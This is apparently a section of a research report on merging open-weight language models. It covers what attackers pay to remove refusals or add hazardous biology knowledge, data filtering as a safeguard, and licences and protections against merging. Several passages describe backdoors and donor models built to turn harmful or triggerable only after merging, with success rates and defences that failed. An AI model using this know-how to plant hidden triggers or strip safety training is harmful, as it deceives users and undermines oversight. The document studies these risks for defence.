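Teaching a model something new costs more. To test a safeguard, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens of specialised biology text. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, which costs about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. The text was far more expensive, as it came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

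The same team also trained its models from scratch. One took 15,632 GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost about $47,000 at the same hourly price. That model was weaker than other open models of its size.

The table divides fine-tuning into two rows because the costs are so different.

| Route | Money | Data | Skill | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download a finished model | Nothing, apart from a computer to run it | None | Installing a program | The exact model wanted |
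| Merge donors | Almost nothing, or up to several hundred dollars with a search | None, or some test questions for a search | Choosing donors and testing merges | Compatible donors that together have everything wanted |
| Fine-tune to remove refusals | Less than $200 | About 100 examples | Running a training program | A model that already has the ability |
| Fine-tune to add a skill | About $100 in GPU time, plus the data | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars' worth | Training, and expertise in the subject | A suitable base model |
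| Train from scratch | About $47,000 for a small, weak model, and millions for a strong one | Hundreds of billions of tokens | A specialised team | A large GPU cluster and enough text |

Each successive route in the table costs more but depends less on what other people have published. If the finished model already exists, an attacker has no reason to do more than download it. Merging is useful only when no such model exists but suitable donor models are available.

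### What merging saves

The saving depends on the cheapest alternative. Suppose the maker of donor A spent $50,000 on expert data and the maker of donor B spent $30,000, and neither published the data. Someone who wants both skills in one model could download A and fine-tune it for B's skill, at a cost of about $30,000. Merging avoids this expense. It doesn't save the other $50,000, because A was free to download anyway. In general,

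saving from merging ≈ total cost of the donors − cost of the most expensive donor.

If donor B contributes only its lack of refusals, its share of the cost is at most about $200. An attacker who wants to remove a fine-tune's refusals therefore saves at most about $200 by merging the model with an uncensored donor instead of training them out. The merge may also weaken the skill that made the fine-tune attractive.

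Merging takes less expertise than training, and Song and Zheng point out that the arithmetic operations that add safety training to a model can also remove it. But attackers can download ready-made tools for removing refusals, so merging probably gives them only a small advantage.

Sokhansanj suggests that merging can make uncensored models less safe. The most compliant of the 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested was a merge, and it refused less often than one of its donors, which was also in the test. This one example is weak evidence, because the merge may have got its compliance from another donor.

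The formula gives a larger saving when both donors were expensive. Even then, it can overstate the benefit to an attacker, who may be able to split a task between two models instead of merging them. Sokhansanj cites a team that completed a harmful task in roughly this way, using an uncensored model for the first part and a more capable, safety-trained model for the rest. Merging is more useful when a single answer requires both skills together, as in Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model. But a good merge of that kind may require a search, which reduces the saving.

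Merging saves an attacker nothing if no donor has the skill. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging instruction-tuned models with their own base models made them less cautious but not more knowledgeable. The study used Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language worsened until they were about as bad as the base model's. Scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

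The study concludes that such merges add no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model. This is reasonable for a merge of a base with its own instruction-tuned version, but it doesn't apply if the merge includes a third donor with a dangerous capability that the base lacks.

### Deep Ignorance: a base model that never learned the skill

Developers can try to make sure that no fine-tune of their base model starts out with a dangerous skill. O'Brien and colleagues did this by removing hazardous biology from the pretraining data, then measured how hard it was to put the knowledge back.

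The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, drawn from scientific papers on subjects such as dangerous viruses. This strong filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. In a weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored many of them. Even the most thorough review added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

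To measure the effect, the team used the biology part of WMDP. Its questions are harmless in themselves, but people who know the answers tend to know more dangerous things too. Three language models could answer 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone, so the team excluded those questions from the multiple-choice test. In a second version of the test, the model rates each possible answer separately and can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

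| Score (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, while their general knowledge fell only slightly. Their multiple-choice scores stayed well above 25%, perhaps because a model can rule out some wrong answers without knowing the right one.

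The team then fine-tuned the models on the 305 million tokens of biology text for 10,000 steps, and the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. Developers had previously relied on safeguards added after pretraining, which other researchers could usually undo within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signals when it handles a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not undo the effect of filtering.

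The resistance is less impressive when measured in money, since ten thousand steps cost about $100 in GPU time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. Good text on a dangerous subject might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert input, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than the harmless stand-in they used.

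The experiment is also limited because its models were small, had no chat training and only answered short questions. Filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search engine could supply part of what they lacked. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and hazardous text in the prompt when the two were used together.

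Filtering also does little to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, and not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If so, an attacker could still remove a filtered model's refusals for less than $200, but the model would lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

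O'Brien and colleagues did not test merging. They pretrained their filtered and unfiltered models separately, though with the same architecture. The loss barriers between separately trained models suggest that averaging the two would not restore the missing knowledge. If so, the fine-tunes of a filtered base model would form a new donor pool, and none of them would have the dangerous knowledge until somebody paid to add it. An attacker could use an unfiltered model instead, so filtering one base model helps only if no equally capable unfiltered open model exists.

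### If one person pays and publishes

Suppose somebody spends $50,000 on data, fine-tunes a filtered model for much longer than O'Brien and colleagues did, and succeeds in teaching it the missing knowledge. Everyone else still faces the full cost if the model stays private, but they need only download it if it is published. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore protects only until someone publishes a successful model.

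Merging would also let people combine the new knowledge with other fine-tunes of the same base, such as one with better chat training or greater skill at using software. By the formula above, they would save the cost of making those fine-tunes.

This is an inference, because the experiments described here don't include such a merge. The best evidence for it comes from harmless topics. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a medical fine-tune kept most of its lead after this kind of arithmetic, and detailed knowledge of a single document also survived.

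Other results suggest that merging may not preserve a dangerous capability. Horoi and colleagues found that merging destroys much of what donors have memorised about unusual examples, and rare technical facts may be similarly fragile. Merges of many donors also keep only a small part of each one's training. An attacker could give the dangerous donor a larger share of the merge, but would then lose more of the others' training. If the filtered model is hard to teach in the first place, the resulting donor will be weak and add little to the merge.

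It is also uncertain whether anyone would publish such a donor. Someone planning an attack has little reason to share an expensive model and draw attention to it. A more likely source is a company or university that makes a specialist model for legitimate research and doesn't expect misuse. Sokhansanj searched for models with weaker refusals, so the survey doesn't measure how many specialist models have added hazardous knowledge.

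### How one unsafe donor affects a merge

People with no harmful aims can also end up with a model that doesn't refuse. In an early paper on this problem, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods pass on a donor's lack of safety training along with its skills. The contaminated Mistral models passed on memorised test answers in the same way.

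It is easy to include an unsafe donor in a merge by accident. In the experiment with random public fine-tunes, each set of 12 included at least one whose maker had removed its refusals. A random choice of six from those 12 would include such a model at least half the time. A benchmark of school science or medical questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

If all the donors are safe, merging by itself seems to do little harm. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that the ten possible pairwise merges of five task-specific models complied with almost none of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The researchers asked directly, without any tricks for getting round refusals, so the test was fairly easy to pass. Safety training can also spread through merging, as it did when Huang and colleagues added Meta's chat vector to their Chinese model.

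Milder problems are harder to rule out. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes ordinary merges that gave borderline answers to harmful or ambiguous requests. These answers had drifted from the safety-trained donor's, but often not far enough for an automatic toxicity filter to block them. The paper's method restricts a merge to stay closer to that donor's behaviour.

An attacker can also alter donor models so that the danger appears only after merging. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrated this with nine language models and four merging methods. The altered donors still refused harmful requests when tested individually, but their merges gave harmful answers to up to 85.4% of requests. Anyone who wants a safe merge therefore has to test the merge itself, not just the donors.

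This test takes little compute. A model with 8 billion weights can answer 200 harmful requests in about eight seconds on an H100, and another model can mark the answers. Someone who has searched through 1,000 merges needs to test only the one they intend to use. If a merge of 12 donors fails, remaking and retesting it 12 times, with a different donor left out each time, will often show which one is responsible.

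### Donors that carry hidden behaviour

A test of refusals won't catch a *backdoor*, which is misbehavior that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a rare word. The maker of the donor model knows the trigger, but the person merging the model does not.

Merging usually weakens backdoors because it dilutes each donor's training. But *BadMerging* (Zhang et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can design a backdoor that survives merging in image models, and *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2025) showed the same for language models. The second paper assumed that the attacker publishes a single donor and doesn't know which other donors people will merge it with, or by what method.

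In their main test on Llama-3-8B, they merged one poisoned donor with two clean ones. An ordinary backdoor worked every time in the donor but never in the merged model. The version of BadMerging that they adapted for language models didn't work even before merging. With all four merging methods, their own backdoor still worked on 91.8% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger, including inputs for the clean donors' tasks.

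The poisoned donor also looked normal, scoring 80.8% on its advertised task, the same as a clean version. A model merged from it by task arithmetic scored 74.4% on that task, compared with 77.8% for a merge of clean donors. With 500 test questions, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and a real user would have no clean version for comparison. Yuan and colleagues tried three defences, including rewording the inputs and pruning the model, and none worked well.

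The demonstration was simple, however. The hidden behaviour was printing one fixed, harmless word, and the donors were adapters for short classification tasks. A complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure software only for certain users, may be harder to preserve through a merge. Repeated merging may also weaken a backdoor. Some donors' contributions fell below 1% in the ancestry of the Beagle models, and a backdoor might not survive that much dilution.

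Searching for an unknown trigger quickly becomes impractical as the trigger gets longer. Suppose the trigger is a single word from a list of 50,000, and that checking one word takes 100 tokens. An H100 running a model with 8 billion weights can check the whole list in a little over three minutes. Checking all 2.5 billion ordered pairs of words would take about 2,800 GPU-hours and cost $8,300. Checking every sequence of three words would cost more than $400 million. These figures assume that the tester would recognise the bad behaviour immediately, which is easy if the model outputs a fixed word but not if it writes a program with a subtle error.

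People who merge models can instead use only donors from makers they trust. This excludes many of the hobbyists who make public donor pools so large, and it doesn't help much if the trusted makers have used strangers' models themselves. Tracing a model's ancestors can also be difficult, as it was for LeoScorpius.

Full retraining avoids other people's backdoors only if the base model and the training data are clean, but it requires trusting fewer strangers. For a small fine-tune with suitable data already available, merging saves about ten dollars in GPU time. Even a partial search for backdoor triggers can cost hundreds of times as much, so training the model themselves may be cheaper for anyone who needs to be sure about hidden behaviour.

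## Attempts to keep a fine-tune out of merges

Some makers don't want other people to merge their fine-tunes. A company may publish a specialist model to show customers what it can do, and then find the same skill in a competitor's product. Other makers may worry that somebody will combine their model with an unsafe donor. Makers can alter the weights so that merges fail, plant a fingerprint that shows up in merges, attach a licence, or keep the model private. Only keeping the model private stops someone determined to use it, and that protection ends if the model leaks.

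### Weights that work only on their own

Merging works because fine-tunes of one base model keep their units in the same positions. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) proposed breaking this match before publishing a model. Their method, PaRaMS, shuffles the units inside a layer along with their connections, so the model still works but its units no longer line up with those of other fine-tunes of the same base.

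A network with two hidden units shows the effect. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and then multiplies it by its outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two units' results.

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for input 1 | Output for input −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Shuffled | −1, 2 | 1, 3 | 6 | 1 |
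| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first two networks behave identically, but averaging their weights produces a network that doesn't work. PaRaMS looks for the shuffle that moves the weights furthest from the base model's.

PaRaMS alters attention blocks differently. These blocks multiply numbers called queries by others called keys, so the maker can scale one up and the other down by the same factor without changing the product. If a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 become 20 and 0.3, the product is still 6. Averaging the altered pair with the original gives 11 and 1.65, whose product is about 18 instead of 6.

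To test the method, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP image models on seven tasks and merged them in pairs. Without protection, a merge of the house-number and traffic-sign models scored 94.6% and 94.3% on the two tasks. When they protected only the house-number model, the merge scored 13.3% and 2.0%, about as well as guessing, so protecting one model ruined the merge's performance on both tasks. The other pairs gave similar results, as did eight merging methods and merges of up to seven models. Merges with a protected version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, produced little more than noise.

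The method is weaker for adapters, where the team could use only the scaling. On a test of recognising emotions in text, protection lowered the accuracy of merged Llama 2 fine-tunes from 97.6% to 21.4%, but merged adapters fell only from 96.1% to 52.7%. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) treats adapters as a gap in this kind of protection and proposes adding the resistance during fine-tuning instead.

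### How long the protection lasts

Shuffling and scaling lose no information, so someone who knows how the protection works can try to undo it. Wei and colleagues tested this themselves by merging the house-number model with six other fine-tunes:

| Protection | What the person merging does | Accuracy of the merge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Merges as usual | 84.1 |
| PaRaMS | Merges as usual | 7.1 |
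| PaRaMS | Tries to undo the protection | 80.3 |
| PaRaMS, with a tenth of the weights set to zero | Tries to undo the protection | 64.4 |
| PaRaMS, with a tenth of the weights set to zero | Trains a copy on the model's answers | 82.3 |

Setting weights to zero loses information, which makes the protection harder to reverse. It also lowered the protected model's accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

The last row describes distillation. The person merging collects unlabelled examples, has the protected model answer them, trains a fresh copy of the base model on the answers, and merges that copy. Wei and colleagues consider this impractical because it costs more than fine-tuning a new model. They are probably right about the cost of computing, but the protected model also supplies labels that the person merging might otherwise have to pay for. If the protected model's maker paid experts $50,000 for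 examples, distillation could still be a cheap way to copy much of the skill.

Later protections have not worked much better. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented MergeLock, which alters only the attention blocks but mixes their numbers more thoroughly. They reported that merges lost about 95% of their performance and that trying to repair them recovered only about 5%. Nine months later, Guo, Zheng and colleagues undid MergeLock, PaRaMS and a third method without knowing which one the maker had used (*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, 2026). On eight image tasks, merges averaged 67.2% with no protection, 5.1% with MergeLock, and 66.4% after Guo and colleagues removed it.

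Guo and colleagues also propose a defence that withstood their own attack. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes another defence, which spreads the important information more evenly through the weights before disturbing them. Either may last longer than earlier defences, but makers are always at a disadvantage because they have to choose a defence before publishing and can't change files that people have already downloaded. Anyone who keeps a copy can therefore wait for a better attack.

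However, a company that wants a head start on its competitors needs protection only until a new base model makes the donor obsolete, so nine months could be enough. That would help much less if the maker is worried about a dangerous skill, because an attacker may be content with an old model.

These methods also don't address an attacker's most likely approach, which is to train the protected model further. The alterations leave the model working normally and aren't designed to prevent further training, so someone who wants a protected specialist model without its refusals can probably still train the refusals out without merging anything.

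### Fingerprints that survive merging

A maker who can't prevent merging may still want to prove that it happened. One way is to train the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives that answer, it probably contains the maker's weights. This works even when the other party offers the model only as an online service, because the maker only has to send it the prompt. Such a fingerprint is in effect a harmless backdoor, so merging tends to weaken it.

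Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, tested two existing ways of marking a model. One was a watermark that makes the model identify itself when it runs at full precision, and the other was a fingerprint of the kind just described. They marked Llama 2 Chat and merged it with WizardMath in nine proportions, using four methods. They counted a merge as good if it kept at least 70% of Llama's refusals and 70% of WizardMath's accuracy in mathematics. In the good merges, the watermark appeared in at most 23% of answers, while the fingerprint always appeared.

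This result depends heavily on what counts as a good merge. With plain task arithmetic, the fingerprint never appeared when Llama's share was 30% or less. Those merges failed the standard because they lost most of Llama's refusals, but they kept at least two-thirds of WizardMath's mathematics score. Someone who wanted a mathematics model with a little of Llama's conversational style might be happy with one of them. Only a few merges met the standard, and each score came from 50 questions.

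*MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) tested the same fingerprint in WizardMath, with less encouraging results. The fingerprint nearly disappeared whenever WizardMath made up 50% or less of the merge, even when the merged model still performed well.

Their own method, MergePrint, prepares the fingerprint for dilution. The maker doesn't know which donors other people will add, so the base model stands in for them:

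simulated merge = base + 0.1 × (maker's model − base).

1. The maker picks an answer, such as the word "transformer". A program then searches for a prompt that makes this answer fairly likely in the maker's model but not in the base model. The prompt it finds looks like gibberish.
2. The program adjusts the maker's model until the simulated merge gives the chosen answer, even though it contains only a tenth of the maker's task vector.

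The whole process takes less than ten minutes and changed WizardMath's scores on ten benchmarks by an average of 0.15 points. The fingerprint remained detectable in two-model merges containing only 10% of WizardMath, and in most merges of up to seven models in equal shares. It disappeared from a TIES merge once the team added Swallow, a Japanese model. None of the seven unmarked models the team tested gave the secret answer. Guessing the prompt is hard because it has 174 characters and the answer stopped appearing when a fifth of them were wrong.

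Those tests stop at a share of 10%, and real merges often go lower. EmbeddedLLM's merge of 14 donors gave each about 7%. A donor's share also halves each time someone merges its descendant in equal parts with an unrelated model, so after four rounds it is 6.25%, below the tested range. By then the maker's contribution to the final model is also small, so losing the fingerprint is less serious.

MergePrint doesn't survive distillation, because ordinary questions never trigger the secret answer, so a copy never learns it. It also can't detect models that people run privately, because a maker can send test prompts to a company's chatbot but not to a model on an attacker's laptop.

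Even with a clear match, the maker has to show that they chose the prompt and answer in advance. Otherwise, someone could search for a suitable prompt afterwards and claim a model they had nothing to do with. Once the maker discloses the prompt in a dispute, others can train their models to stop giving the chosen answer. Yamabe and colleagues call their verification procedure somewhat naive and say that society needs policies on using fingerprints as evidence. The other party must also have broken a rule, normally the terms of a licence.

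### Licences

Most popular models have licences that allow merging. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Permissive licences let people modify and republish a model for almost any purpose if they keep the licence notice. Other licences forbid commercial use, ban particular applications, or are *copyleft*, meaning that anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same terms.

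Such conditions often disappear when someone makes a derivative of a model. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of models and their derivatives on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 15% of pairs, usually from restrictive or commercial to permissive or copyleft. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it bans uses such as sexual chatbots. When derivatives of Gemma carry a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has any such rule.

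Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness may also contribute, since choosing a licence on Hugging Face takes only a few seconds. The study doesn't report merges separately or show how many of the changes broke the parent's terms, and some makers may have had permission.

Other research suggests that violations are common. Duan and colleagues, whom Laufer and colleagues cite, looked for breaches of copyleft licences among the derivatives in a set of about 15,000 models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into the software that uses them and found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of cases. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains behind software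 built on language models. Conflicts between models and their base models mostly involved a permissive licence and a special AI licence.

Merging makes compliance harder because the merged model must satisfy the licences of all its parent models at once. The table shows the likely result if each licence is valid and covers merges.

| Licences of the two donors | What the publisher of the merge has to do |
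|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | Keep both notices |
| Apache 2.0 and a non-commercial licence | Allow only non-commercial use |
| Two licences that ban different uses | Pass on both sets of bans |
| GPL and OpenRAIL-M | Get permission from one of the makers, or don't publish |

With the last pair, a publisher cannot comply with both licences, because the GPL forbids the use restrictions that BigCode's OpenRAIL-M requires. The GPL, a copyleft software licence that some people also use for models, requires derivatives to carry the same licence and allows no extra restrictions. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), OpenRAIL-M requires anyone who shares a modified model to include the same or similar restrictions on its use.

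All donors in a pool also inherit the terms of their base model. Even if the maker of a Llama fine-tune labels it Apache 2.0, Meta's conditions still apply, and someone who trusts the label may break them without knowing. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) points out that the problem grows with each generation because obligations pass down through chains of fine-tuning and merging. Checking a model like NeuralBeagle14 would mean reading the licences of more than 20 ancestors, some of which are no longer online.

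It is unclear how much of this a court would enforce. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which protects human authors' work and so may not cover weights, which a training program produces. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) says there is no consensus on whether ordinary open-source licences can govern weights. If copyright doesn't cover them, a maker might have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms. It is also unsettled how small a donor model's share of a merge has to be before the merge stops counting as a derivative of that model.

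Enforcing a licence is rarely worth the trouble for a hobbyist. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) describes tools for detecting licence violations as "severely lacking". Fingerprints could help, but somebody still has to find the suspect models and pay a lawyer.

Licences work best on companies that have something to lose, such as Sakana AI, which replaced WizardMath because of its licence. A licence that forbids fraud won't deter someone who is planning it.

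### Leaks and removals

Keeping a fine-tune private avoids these difficulties unless someone steals it. In October 2022, an intruder leaked the image model of NovelAI, a company that sells access to its AI tools. NovelAI had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw in the style of Japanese animation. Because Stable Diffusion was public, anyone who had the leaked file could merge it with the many public fine-tunes of the same base model. The leaked weights reportedly went into many community models, and then into merges of those models. It is hard to establish how many, because people who merge stolen weights have good reason not to disclose them.

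A company faces less risk of unwanted merging if its leaked model was built on a private base. People can still run the model, but they can't merge it with other fine-tuned models until someone makes compatible ones.

Platforms can remove a model, but they can't recall copies that users have already downloaded. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media later reported that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Copies of Marcoroni-7B-v3 also remained after its makers deleted the original.

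Removal is much more effective if it comes early. Suppose that each person who has downloaded a model has a one in a thousand chance of uploading it again after its removal. With *n* downloaders acting independently, the chance that nobody does so is 0.999ⁿ:

| People who downloaded it before removal | Chance that no copy reappears |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but any similar figure gives the same pattern. Most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so a platform could probably remove most of them for good. It would have little chance of removing the popular ones, which are the most likely to have been used in merges.

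Merges can also preserve a donor after a platform removes it. If somebody has averaged donors A and B, the merge still holds half of A's task vector after A is taken down. Anyone who has the merge and B can recover A, since A = 2 × merge − B. In the three-weight model at the beginning, the first weight is 1.15 in the half-and-half merge and 0.9 in B, so the formula gives 2 × 1.15 − 0.9 = 1.4, which is exactly A's value. Rounding makes this slightly inexact in real models, and methods such as TIES discard some of the information. To remove a harmful donor thoroughly, a platform therefore has to find its merges too, which is difficult when their makers haven't named their sources.

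Removing a donor model from a platform doesn't stop an attacker who already has the file, but it does keep other people from finding the model by accident. Companies are also unlikely to build on a model that a platform has taken down. Hosting services may stop running it too, which matters most for large models that few people can run at home.

### What restriction costs other people

Restrictions most hurt people who obey them and can't afford an alternative. Cong and colleagues merged two 7-billion-weight models in about a minute and a half on a GPU, and in 2 to 13 minutes on an ordinary processor, depending on the method. A student or a small clinic can therefore combine two donors without renting hardware. If they aren't allowed to use one of the donors, they have to collect data and fine-tune, which might cost $5,000 per skill under the earlier assumptions.

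Protecting some fine-tunes removes a larger share of a pool's possible pairs than of its models, because both models in a pair must be usable. If 30 of 100 makers protect their fine-tunes, the number of possible pairs falls from 4,950 to 2,415, or by about half. The pool may lose an even larger share of its value, since the makers who spent the most on their models have the most reason to protect them.

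Protection against merging could also lead companies to publish more fine-tuned models. Some publish nothing because they fear that competitors will take their work, and a protected model that people can use on its own is better for the public than a private one. Nobody knows how many of these companies would publish if they could protect their models. Attacks on PaRaMS and MergeLock have succeeded, so companies have little reason to rely on that kind of protection yet.

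MergeLock offers a compromise, because its alterations depend on a secret key that the maker can give to people who have permission to merge. A company could give the key to universities and charities for free and charge its competitors for it. But someone has to handle the requests, which few hobbyists would bother to do, and anyone with the key could restore the model and publish it.

The case for technical restrictions is weak for most fine-tunes. The typical public donor model cost little to train and adds little to a merge, so its maker gives up almost nothing by sharing it. A model with a rare and dangerous skill is different, because one careless release could save many attackers the cost of the data. Its maker has to decide whether to restrict access before the first upload, while withholding the weights or limiting them to vetted users can still keep them out of circulation.
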